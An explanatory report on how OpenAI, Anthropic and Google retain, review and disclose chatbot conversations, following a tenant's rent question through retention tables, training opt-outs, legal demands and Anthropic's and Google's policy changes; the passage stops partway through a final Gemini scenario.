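# How AI Providers' Data Policies Shape Users' Legal Exposure and Safety Monitoring

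## What happens to a chat after it is sent

Companies that run AI chatbots keep much of what people type. Each provider's data policies state how long it stores a chat (the retention period), who may read it and who may receive it. The retention period starts at a specified event, such as when the user creates or deletes the chat. Besides affecting everyday privacy, these terms determine what a court, the police or an opponent in a lawsuit could later obtain, and how much material the provider has for finding people who misuse its product.

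The terms are not easy to find. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of six US developers as of May 2025. To work out what OpenAI does with conversations in ChatGPT, the most used chatbot in the United States, they had to read six documents: the main privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four FAQ pages. OpenAI has since revised its policy, but the answer is still spread across many pages.

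Take a tenant with a personal ChatGPT account who asks one evening whether it is lawful to withhold rent, and uploads the lease.

### The copies

That conversation can leave several records, and they do not all expire at the same time. The retention periods below come from the 10 September version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and from the company's help pages and announcements.

| Record | How long OpenAI keeps it | What starts the clock |
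|---|---|---|
| Chat in the visible history | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | The user's deletion |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Not stated; presumably the chat itself |
| Server log and usage data | As long as OpenAI needs it; no fixed period | Not stated |
| Content or account banned for breaking the rules | No fixed period | Not stated |
| Safety summary of earlier chats | "A limited time"; no number of days | Not stated |
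| De-identified copy for training | No fixed period; survives deletion of the chat | Not stated |
| Chat that a reviewer opens | No separate period | Not stated |

The tenant's chat stays in the account's history indefinitely unless the tenant deletes it. (Google's Gemini had a default limit of 18 months when King and colleagues read its policy.) Archiving moves the chat out of the way but does not change how long OpenAI keeps it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. The company then schedules it for permanent erasure within 30 days, unless it has already separated a de-identified copy from the account or has to keep the chat for security or legal reasons. Deleting the chat may not delete the lease, because ChatGPT can save files separately in a Library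 or Space, and the tenant has to delete it there too. If the chat drew data from a connected app such as Gmail, OpenAI keeps that data until the user deletes the chat, even if the user has disconnected the app.

Temporary chat is a mode the user picks before writing. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, such a chat stays out of the history, creates no memories and does not train OpenAI's models, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. An ordinary chat deleted soon after it is written may stay on OpenAI's systems for about as long. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one and is retained like any other. If the chat uses a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to an outside service, that service applies its own policy and may keep the data for longer than 30 days.

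The server log records the user's internet address and browser, the date and time of the chat, and how the person used the service. OpenAI does not state how many days it keeps the log, only that this depends on business, safety and legal needs.

In abuse review, software or people check chats for breaches of the provider's rules or signs of serious harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the automated tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. When these tools flag a chat, trained staff assess it together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If OpenAI then bans the content or the account, it may keep the data to protect its services, again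 with no stated limit. The privacy policy has no specific rule for chats that a reviewer clears, but its general wording about keeping data "to address fraud and abuse" is broad enough to cover them.

Since May 2026, ChatGPT may also create a new record based on a user's chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that a model writes about earlier conversations when they contain signs of suicide risk, self-harm or violence. Ordinary chats, such as a question about rent, should not produce one.

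The copy used for training is harder to trace. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in the training data. The page does not describe those steps. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders do not know what data AI companies remove or how they clean it. These details matter because removing a name from the tenant's chat does little to protect privacy if the text still contains the flat's address.

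Human review, in which the provider's staff or contractors read chats, overlaps with training and abuse checks. OpenAI allows it for four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models. The company logs this access and limits it to authorised people. It advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

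### Three separate controls

A training opt-out is a setting that stops a provider from using a person's chats to train models. In ChatGPT it is a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and people easily mistake it for a general privacy switch. If the tenant turns it off, new conversations will no longer train the models, but saved chats will remain stored, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The automated checks continue, and the opt-out removes only the last of the four reasons for human review.

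If the tenant opts out of training but later clicks thumbs down on a bad answer, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training.

Deleting a chat ends storage of the account's copy but does not withdraw a de-identified copy that has already gone to training. Temporary chat comes closest to combining the controls because it shortens storage and prevents training, but it does not stop abuse review. Turning off memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, does not disable the safety features that use limited context from those conversations.

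### Consumer terms and commercial terms

All of this applies to the tenant because the account is personal. Most providers have consumer terms for personal accounts and commercial terms for businesses and for developers who use an API, which lets their own software send text to the model. The two differ in what the company may do with content beyond running the service. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in a database of companies' terms, reproduces OpenAI's consumer clause, which lets the company use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. In its business terms, OpenAI promises not to use customer content to develop or improve its services.

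Storage also differs. OpenAI (2026) states in its privacy commitments to businesses that customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare set their own retention periods. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for the API, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Some API features store material separately until the customer deletes it.

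Some customers can also obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a commercial arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI must approve each customer, who then becomes responsible for users' compliance with OpenAI's rules. Under ZDR, features that need storage still store data, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models, after written notice, where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

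King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get by default a protection that consumers must ask for. That description is fair for training, but employees do not necessarily gain privacy from their employer, because the administrators of a business account can read the content of the accounts they manage. If the tenant had typed the question into a work account, the employer might have been able to see it.

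### Notice, contract, evidence

In the United States, a data policy's first legal function is to give consumers notice. The Federal Trade Commission can require businesses to tell consumers what they do with data and to abide by those statements, so the policy's wording has some force even though few people read it.

The terms of use are a contract. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a person enters into it by accepting the terms or by using the service. OpenAI describes its privacy policy only as a document that "explains" how it handles personal information. The permission to use content is in the terms, while most of the detail about storage is in the privacy policy and the help pages.

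In a dispute, lawyers read the same policies as evidence. They may want to know what records should exist, or whether a user who had agreed to the terms could reasonably expect a conversation to stay confidential. The date of a policy matters because the wording that counts may be the one in force when the user typed the question. For example, the 10 September version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) followed one dated 18 May.

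### How a chat leaves the provider

A provider can disclose a chat voluntarily. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities or other third parties to protect people's safety, or if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law. The company says it notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

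Its rules for answering government requests are tighter. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of chats. A warrant is an order that a judge issues after finding sufficient grounds for a search. Authorities need only a subpoena for other data, which is a formal demand for records or testimony that officials or lawyers can often issue without a judge's prior approval. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, makes the same distinction in its own reports, where prompts and responses count as content but names and email addresses do not. OpenAI's policy makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise, OpenAI tells the user before disclosing any data, unless the law forbids it or notice would cause harm.

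In the tenant's case, the landlord's lawyer is the more likely reader. During discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, the lawyer can most easily get the chat by demanding it from the tenant, who can export it from the account. The lawyer may instead serve a civil subpoena on OpenAI through a California court. OpenAI (2026) warns that it may object if the lawyer has not first exhausted discovery from the other party, and that it will notify the user where legally possible and appropriate. When OpenAI is a party to a lawsuit, its opponents can ask for the chats of people unconnected to the case. A court can also order a party to keep material it would otherwise delete. One such preservation order suspended the deletion of ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

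OpenAI passes content to hosting companies and other service providers that work on its instructions, and it sends selected portions to contractors for labelling and safety work. It says it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. In a sale of the company, a reorganisation or a bankruptcy, its policy allows OpenAI to show personal data to the other parties while they examine the deal, and to transfer it to a successor "along with other assets".

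### What storage makes possible

Nearly all these routes can force a provider to hand over only what it still holds. Under OpenAI's policy for governments, an agency that expects to need a chat can ask the company to preserve it for 90 days, and for another 90 on renewal, while the agency seeks a warrant. OpenAI warns that without such a request, the records may no longer exist. OpenAI told ZDR customers that the 2025 preservation order did not affect them. Under that arrangement, there should be little text to preserve.

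The same limit applies to safety monitoring, because a provider can detect only the misuse it can still see. Automated systems can check a message as it arrives without storing it long term, and that may be enough to catch an openly harmful request. They do worse when the harmful purpose is spread over several harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for zero data retention judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across many interactions.

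Some evidence suggests that looking across conversations helps. When OpenAI tested safety summaries that spanned several conversations, the default ChatGPT model's rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI designed both the system and the tests, and the tests measured how well the chatbot replied, not how many dangerous users the company caught.

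Providers may also be able to detect misuse without keeping text they can read. OpenAI is introducing a method called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of an alert but not the text that triggered it. If this works as described, someone with a subpoena would probably have to get the text from the customer. OpenAI offers the method to API customers, so the ordinary retention periods still apply to the tenant, who has a personal account.

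## Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms: five years of storage in return for training data

A provider can change the terms of a personal account while someone is still using it. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train its models on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and that it would store chats for five years if users allowed the training. Under a previous version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on a user's chats only if its safety systems had flagged them, the user had reported them, or the user had "explicitly opted in".

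### What changed

The new terms applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and to the programming tool Claude Code when used through those accounts. They did not apply to services under Anthropic's commercial terms, such as Claude for Work, Claude for Education and the API, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Users first had until 28 September to choose. Anthropic then extended the deadline to 8 October, according to the change log in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, users on these plans had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude.

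The terms covered new chats and old ones that the user resumed. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the material Anthropic may use for training includes "the entire related conversation", so adding one message to a chat from 2024 appears to bring the whole chat under the new terms. Anthropic does not train on files in a connected service such as Google Drive unless the user copies their content into the chat. It also does not train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training.

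These rules are still broadly in place. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a machine-written record of the policy's versions, dates the newest one 10 September 2026 and lists changes only to its section on Korea. But the storage details are on a help page, *How long do you store my data?*, and Anthropic has changed the wording there. In October 2025, the page said that Anthropic "will retain your data for up to 5 years" if the user allows training. By July 2026, it said that Anthropic "may" keep the data for up to five years "in a de-identified format", meaning without the user's name and other direct identifiers. The new wording is better for users, but the change log doesn't mention it. King and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy but not about changes to the pages beneath it.

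For consumers who refuse training, Anthropic's 30-day retention period starts when they delete a chat, according to its help page. The chat leaves their history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days. The page gives no end date for chats that the user never deletes, so these could stay in the account for years. Anthropic told these users that they would "continue with our existing 30-day data retention period", which is easy to misread as meaning that it deletes chats a month after they are written. API customers' prompts and answers are deleted automatically within 30 days of Anthropic receiving or generating them, with some exceptions, according to the company's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

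### One chat under each choice

Suppose the tenant asks Claude about the rent on 10 January 2026, clicks thumbs down on the answer the same day, and deletes the chat on 10 March. The table shows how long each record could last under the current help page. The dates for flagged material assume that Anthropic's systems flag the chat on 10 January.

| Record | Training allowed | Training refused | What starts the clock |
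|---|---|---|---|
| Chat in the account, if the tenant never deletes it | No end date | No end date | Nothing until deletion |
| Chat in the account, after deletion | Until 9 April 2026 | Until 9 April 2026 | The user's deletion |
| De-identified copy for training | Until 10 January 2031 | No copy | Not stated; presumably the chat |
| Conversation stored with the thumbs down | Until 10 January 2031 | Until 10 January 2031 | Presumably the click |
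| Text of a flagged chat | Until 10 January 2028 | Until 10 January 2028 | Not stated; presumably the flag |
| Safety score of a flagged chat | Until 10 January 2033 | Until 10 January 2033 | Not stated; presumably the flag |

For chats that aren't flagged or submitted as feedback, a tenant who refuses training can expect the last copy to be deleted within 89 days of writing the chat. If the tenant allows training, a copy could last up to five years. Anthropic may keep copies longer where the law requires it, to resolve a dispute, or to enforce its rules.

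The third row is the least certain. Anthropic promises that a deleted chat will not be used to train future models, although the chat remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Anthropic does not say on its help page whether it erases the de-identified copy or only stops using it. To keep its promise, Anthropic presumably needs a way to match the copy to the deleted chat, so the copy would not be completely separated from the account. OpenAI makes no equivalent promise for ChatGPT.

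Users who refuse training lose much of the benefit if they give a response a thumbs down, because Anthropic then stores the whole conversation with the rating and may train on it after removing the link to the user's ID. A 2024 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data?* listed a longer storage period of ten years.

Anthropic can also keep a flagged chat's text for two years and its safety score, a classifier's rating of the chat, for seven, whether or not the user allows training. These periods date from 2024 or earlier. If someone sued the tenant in 2032, the score might show that software had rated the chat as a violation, with no text left to show whether the rating was right. Anthropic separates flagged text from the user's ID before training safety models on it, but ConductAtlas's comparison of the January and July 2026 policies shows that the company has kept the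 right to reconnect the two to enforce its rules.

### The pop-up

Existing users saw the change in a pop-up window. The Verge's article *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes a heading in large letters, "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", and a big black "Accept" button. A line in smaller print below the button mentioned using chats and coding sessions for training, beside a switch that was already on. Users could choose "Not now" to put off the decision until the deadline. The Verge warned that many would press "Accept" without reading what they were agreeing to.

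Users who clicked that button accepted the new contract, which everyone eventually had to do to keep using Claude, and confirmed whatever position the switch was in.

Anthropic's documents differ on whether this counts as opting in or opting out. The announcementmentions "giving users the choice", and the company's help page on training lists that choice next to cases of "otherwise explicitly opting in", which suggests that leaving the switch on is a form of opting in. But under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may train on chats "unless you opt out". Wheeler (2025) classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. King and colleagues take the same view in their main text, although one of their footnotes mistakenly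 describes a move from opt-out to opt-in.

Anthropic asked every user whether it could train on their data, although its terms didn't require it to ask, since they treat continued use of the service as agreement to new terms. But a person who pressed the largest button and touched nothing else allowed training, whereas under an opt-in rule the same action would have refused it.

King and colleagues cite research suggesting that defaults matter a good deal, because most people leave them alone, especially when a setting has no visible effect on what they are doing. They also object to how companies word the request. They see OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", as an attempt to make people feel guilty for saying no. Anthropic makes a milder appeal of the same kind in its announcement, telling users that by taking part, "you'll help us improve model safety".

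A single setting controls both training and five-year storage, though these could be separate choices. Courts can rely on the policies users accept, as one did with Anthropic's privacy policy in *United States v. Heppner*.

### Do the reasons require five years?

Anthropic's main stated reasons for wanting the chats were that they would help future models improve at skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that when TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, the company referred it to the announcement. Anthropic's reasons may be sincere, but King and colleagues also see a commercial pressure on the whole industry. Developers have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, so their customers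 have become an attractive source of more.

The safety reason has some merit, because a classifier that learns only from violations will probably be bad at recognising innocent questions about poisons or explosives, and ordinary chats supply examples of those. But this is a reason to collect many varied chats, and it does not explain why Anthropic should keep each one for five years. The company already trains safety models on flagged chats, including those of people who opted out, and it keeps that text for at most two years. For its strongest models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets a 30-day retention period for safety purposes.

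A bigger difficulty is that the five-year storage applies only to users who agree to it. If catching abuse depended on long storage, Anthropic would need it most for users who plan to misuse Claude, but they can opt out. De-identification also makes the stored copy less useful for tracing a particular offender.

Model development better justifies a long retention period. A developer may want to use the same data for several generations of a model, and each can take a long time to build. Anthropic's current wording also places the five-year copy in its "model training pipelines", which suggests that training is the main purpose. An outsider can't easily judge whether training requires five years rather than two or three without knowing how long the company keeps using a given chat.

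Users bear much of the risk of longer storage. King and colleagues warn that stored chats are a valuable target for hackers and that civil litigants or the police may seek them. De-identification lowers these risks but does not remove them, since the text may still contain details such as the tenant's address.

### What the other developers were doing

This change brought Anthropic into line with its main US competitors. The Stanford study covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. By some estimates, these six companies had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

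King and colleagues started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to find the policies a new user would see, and collected 28 documents in all. To compare them, they wrote a coding scheme, a list of practices to look for in each document. They based most of it on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main privacy law, and added some items from European law and new ones for AI training. One researcher coded each document and another checked the result. They did not use language models for this work because of the risk of errors.

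The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policy does not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The study's summary table lists Amazon as "Not Specified".

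According to the study, all six companies appear to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Three of them, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, also keep some or all ordinary chats with no fixed limit.

The finding about children is the least secure. King and colleagues write that four of the six companies appear to include children's chats in training. Google does so for users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. The researchers inferred the practice at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because these companies accepted users from age 13 and did not mention treating minors' chats differently. The study is inconsistent about Amazon, because its table shows the company as not allowing accounts for that age group. Microsoft stated that it did not train on the chats of signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18.

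The study also gives a reason to be careful with promises to de-identify data. It cites a Business Insider investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from chat data the contractors shared.

Some of King and colleagues' findings are now out of date. Their study does include Anthropic's switch to training by default, which they caught just before publication. They reported that only Microsoft acknowledged removing particular kinds of personal data from chats before training. OpenAI now states that it reduces the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 announcement that it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". The study also noted that Anthropic did not verify users' ages when they created an account. Since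 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has warned that it may ask some users to prove their age. The study's table lists Anthropic as a company that does not keep chats indefinitely, but this does not fit the current help page, which gives no end date for chats that nobody deletes. OpenAI still keeps chats in the visible history without a limit, as the study found. The entries for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft describe their policies in May 2025, which may have changed since.

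### Changing the terms

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main national limit on a change like Anthropic's is the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), published on the agency's technology blog on 13 February 2024, warns that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. In the post's opening, reprinted in The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025), the agency explains that AI companies constantly want new data and that the easiest place to find it may be among their own users, to whom many of them have already made promises about privacy. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, calls the business incentive to loosen those promises "powerful".

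Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the FTC's warning about quiet policy changes. The agency said a company's conduct may be unfair or deceptive if it starts using consumers' data for AI training, or sharing it with others, and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. It cited a case from two decades earlier, in which it accused Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading programme Hooked on Phonics, of changing its privacy policy without telling customers or getting their consent so that it could share their data with third parties.

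It is less clear what a company has to do to stay within the law. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), another law firm's summary, states in its subtitle that retroactive changes "require consent". But in the text, the firm describes an unacceptable quiet update as one without prominent notice or consent, which leaves open whether clear notice might be enough. A blog post is not a regulation, so only a case could settle this. The penalties can be heavy. King and colleagues list three companies that the FTC ordered to delete the personal data they had used for AI and the algorithms they had built with it. At the time of the study, the FTC had not brought a privacy case of this kind against a major chatbot developer.

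Anthropic's change appears to differ from the conduct in the warning, because the company published an announcement, sent an email, showed every user a pop-up and gave users about six weeks to decide. The new terms also did not apply to old chats unless the user resumed them. Resumed chats are the weak point, because their earlier messages were written when Anthropic promised not to train on them without an explicit opt-in. A regulator might ask whether users understood that resuming an old chat could change the rules for everything in it.

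### What counts as consent

In California, a company does not generally need consent before it trains on an adult's chats. The CCPA allows companies to collect personal data, but gives residents rights over the data a company already holds, such as the right to know what it has, correct or delete it, stop its sale, and limit the use of sensitive information. As King and colleagues describe them, none of these is a right to refuse training. Where the CCPA does require consent, it must be freely given, specific and informed. Accepting broad terms of use does not count, nor does agreement obtained through manipulative design. The law also limits companies to collecting what they need for a stated purpose, but King and colleagues doubt that regulators can easily enforce this against firms whose products depend on having as much data as possible.

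King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in consent for training. The companies' best reply is that a model learns more from a broad range of people than from the few who would volunteer. Microsoft makes a similar argument in its policy, writing that more varied conversations help its models serve different regions and languages. King and colleagues answer that such appeals leave out the risks, which users need to know to judge whether the exchange is worth it.

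Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent, one such basis, requires a clear affirmative act. The regulation's preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes, so a switch that is already on would probably not count as consent, even if the user then pressed "Accept".

Anthropic relies on more than the switch to justify training on users' data. In the January 2026 policy that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company claimed consent as its basis for training on feedback and otherwise relied on "legitimate interests", which allows some uses of data without consent. The July version also cites scientific research. King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that referred to the GDPR similarly claimed legitimate interests.

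That basis applies only if the use is necessary for the company's purpose and does not seriously harm people's rights and freedoms. European authorities have found that Clearview AI, which collects images of faces without permission, does not meet these conditions. According to Wheeler, the interest Anthropic cited in 2025 was to ensure that AI "has a positive impact on society". That aim is so broad that it does little to show why the company needs to keep a particular person's chats for five years.

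## Google's longer storage of Gemini chats with history turned off

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that it would store some conversations with Gemini, its chatbot, for about two months instead of 72 hours. The longer period applies to temporary chats and to the chats of people who have turned off their history, so it mainly affects users who had tried to leave fewer records. In the same announcement, Google introduced a way to keep a chat history without allowing training on it.

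### Two settings in place of one

Until then, a single setting controlled both history and training. Google called it Gemini Apps Activity and later Keep Activity, and turned it on by default for adults with personal accounts. Users who didn't want their chats to train Google's models had to turn it off and lose their history, or remember to start a temporary chat. Paying for Gemini did not appear to change this, as anoni.net's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found no distinction between free and paid plans in Google's help pages.

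Google announced the replacement in a blog post titled "We're updating controls in the Gemini app", quoted in Dellinger's *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (2026). In the post, Google first explains that users can now keep their history while opting out of training, and can still delete chats or change how long Google saves them. It then says that if users turn the new History setting off, it will save their future chats for around two months. International Business Times' *Google Extends Gemini Chat Retention To Two Months, Even With History Off* (2026) reports that the same period applies to temporary chats.

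Reports differ on whether the new settings start on or off. According to Sizov (2026), in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, a Ukrainian news report, both settings will be off for people who had turned Keep Activity off. For people who had left it on, history stays on and they can decide separately about training. Sizov does not report whether training starts on for this group, which is probably the larger one. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, writes that both settings are off by default, without separating the two groups. Sizov's account is more detailed and fits Google's blog post better, since the phrase "opting out" suggests that training starts on for at least some users.

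McNeal's instructions show two boxes in the History menu that allow training. One covers text and uploads, and the other covers audio, as well as video and screen recordings from Gemini Live, the app's voice mode. A user who wants to refuse all training has to leave both unchecked.

Google said the update would reach users worldwide over the following weeks. On 17 November, Dellinger found that the setting in the app still showed the old 72-hour period, although Google had already changed the privacy page on its website.

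The new choices are for personal accounts. Administrators control the history setting on work and school accounts (Aubard, *Vos conversations Gemini ne doivent plus forcément servir à entraîner l'IA*, 2026). Since June 2026, they have also been able to decide whether users can have temporary chats or delete conversations (Google, *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations*, 2026).

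The table lists retention periods for personal accounts. All but the two that changed in November come from the 26 October version of the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub, a help page that contains Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and answers to common questions.

| Record | How long Google keeps it | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with history on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | The chat |
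| Chat with history off | About two months; formerly 72 hours | Not stated; presumably the chat |
| Temporary chat | About two months; formerly 72 hours | Not stated; presumably the chat |
| Chat that a human reviewer has read | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat | Not stated |
| Feedback that a reviewer has read, with the chats collected alongside it | Up to three years | Not stated |
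| Usage information, such as how often someone uses Gemini | Until the user deletes their Google account | Not applicable |
| Data needed for security, abuse prevention or financial records | No fixed period | Not stated |

### Google's reasons

In the blog post, Google gives three purposes for storing chats when history is off: responding to the user, processing feedback, and protecting "Google, its users, and the public". Sizov reports that the updated Hub also mentions possible system failures.

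Most of these purposes do little to explain the longer period. In October, Google wrote that Gemini used only the last 24 hours of chats as context for replies and for feedback. Neither use would require two months of storage unless Google has since extended those windows. Google had already cited system failures in 2024 to justify the 72-hour period. When it launched temporary chats, it also said it kept them for 72 hours so that users could return to them or leave feedback, according to Engadget's *Gemini will remember more (or less) of what you say*.

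The remaining explanation is protection. Google does present the change as a safety measure in its blog post, writing that it is investing in safety and security "as AI systems get smarter". But it describes no particular threat or incident in the passages Dellinger quotes. When Gizmodo asked for its reasons, Google declined to comment and pointed to the post. Sizov reports that Google also did not answer a question about whether the change would affect how people access or review the chats.

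The post and the Hub use nearly the same sentence to describe what Google does with chats when history is off, but only the Hub's version ends "with help from human reviewers". Someone who read only the post would learn that Google uses the chats for protection, but not that a person might read them.

Google announced the change and applied it only to future chats, so it does not closely match the quiet, retroactive amendments that the FTC warned AI companies about in 2024. Still, users could easily miss the longer storage in a post about "updated controls."

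### When human review with history off began

Google had already allowed human review of chats with history off for months before the November update. Dellinger quotes the sentence about human reviewers as part of that update, so a reader could easily conclude that the practice was new.

Google previously told users that if they turned the activity setting off, "future conversations won't be sent for human review", in the 19 November version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2024) and the accompanying answers. The exception was feedback, which trained teams reviewed along with the related chats. The 24 March version of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2025) still advised people to turn the setting off if they wanted to stop review.

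Users objected to a change that let Gemini work with Phone, Messages and WhatsApp while history was turned off. In response, Google repeated to Engadget that such chats "are not being reviewed or used to improve AI models", according to HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection*.

The promise probably disappeared in September 2025. The 18 August version of Google's page (2025) still had the old layout, which had included the advice about stopping review. By 2 September, Google had reorganised the page and renamed the setting Keep Activity. The wording may at first have covered only the product's safety. In November 2026, Google still described the 72-hour storage in the app's setting as a way to "respond to you and help keep Gemini safe".

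Google had adopted the broader wording by 27 March 2026, the date on the notice in the Hub's 5 May version. In that notice, Google told users that even with Keep Activity off, it used their chats to "help protect Google, our users, and the public", partly through human review. Turning the setting off now stopped only the review done to improve Google's services. In the 10 August version, Google added that reviewers could also see temporary chats for these protective purposes.

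Protecting Google and the public is a much wider purpose than keeping a chatbot safe. Google tells European users it may investigate problems including fraud, security risks, technical faults and suspected breaches of its terms. It also mentions updating the classifiers that detect harmful requests.

Since the November update, chats with history off remain available to reviewers for about two months, whereas Google previously would normally delete them after three days.

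### Who the reviewers are

Some of the people who review Gemini chats work for outside contractors, which Google calls its "service providers". Reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. They also check chats for breaches of Google's rules.

In 2024, Google said it chose a random sample of chats for reviewers to read and improve. The October 2026 version refers only to "a subset". Safety checks are presumably less random, since Google says it reviews suspicious activity and flagged interactions. A safety reviewer is therefore unlikely to read a tenant's ordinary question about rent, though Google has not published the odds.

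### Three years of storage after review

When a human reviewer reads a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, along with related data such as the user's language, device type, location and feedback. Deleting the chat from the account does not delete this copy. The April 2024 version of Google's page (2024) already included both the three-year period and the 72-hour limit.

Google's three-year rule seems to cover temporary chats that a reviewer opens for safety reasons. In the October version, Google describes review for product improvement, then safety review, and then writes that "Reviewed chats are retained for up to three years", without limiting the rule to the first kind. A temporary chat reviewed for safety could therefore be kept 18 times as long as the new two-month period.

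Google has narrowed its promise to disconnect chats from users' accounts. In the 2024 and March 2025 versions of its policy, it said it did this before reviewers saw the chats. In the versions from May 2026 onwards, it promises to do so before sending chats to service providers, so Google's own employees may see a chat that is still linked to an account. This has a practical use in abuse cases, because Google can't ban an account if it doesn't know which account a message came from.

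Disconnecting the copy from the account should prevent a contractor from seeing the account name and keep the copy out of searches of Google's records by account. But the text may still identify the tenant, as with other de-identified chats. In 2024, Google said automated tools helped remove identifying information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, from the sample. The October 2026 version does not mention these tools.

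Separating the copy from its author's account also makes it harder for the author to delete. In the May 2026 version, Google says that chats reviewed by service providers aren't deleted when users delete their activity because the chats "aren't connected to your Google Account". Google might still be able to find the text if a court ordered it to search for a particular address or an unusual phrase.

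### What feedback adds

Google can still store chats for longer when users with history turned off give feedback. According to the October version, Google then collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploads and material from connected apps such as Google Photos. Trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to develop its AI models. Google keeps the reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

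Google refers to "chats" in the plural, so the 24-hour window may cover more than the conversation a user rates. If the tenant has history off, asks about the rent in the morning, describes a medical problem at lunch, and clicks thumbs down on a recipe in the evening, all three conversations could go to the reviewers. OpenAI and Anthropic also collect more than the rated answer, but their policies describe taking the conversation that contains it.

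Google may also process chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, and no Gemini setting controls this use. Google does not explain in the notice how it anonymises the data.

### A temporary chat and a legal demand

Suppose the tenant asks Gemini about the rent in a temporary chat on 1 December 2026, after the new rules have taken effect for the account. On 20 December, Google receives a legal demand, such as a warrant, that can be used to obtain the text of chats.

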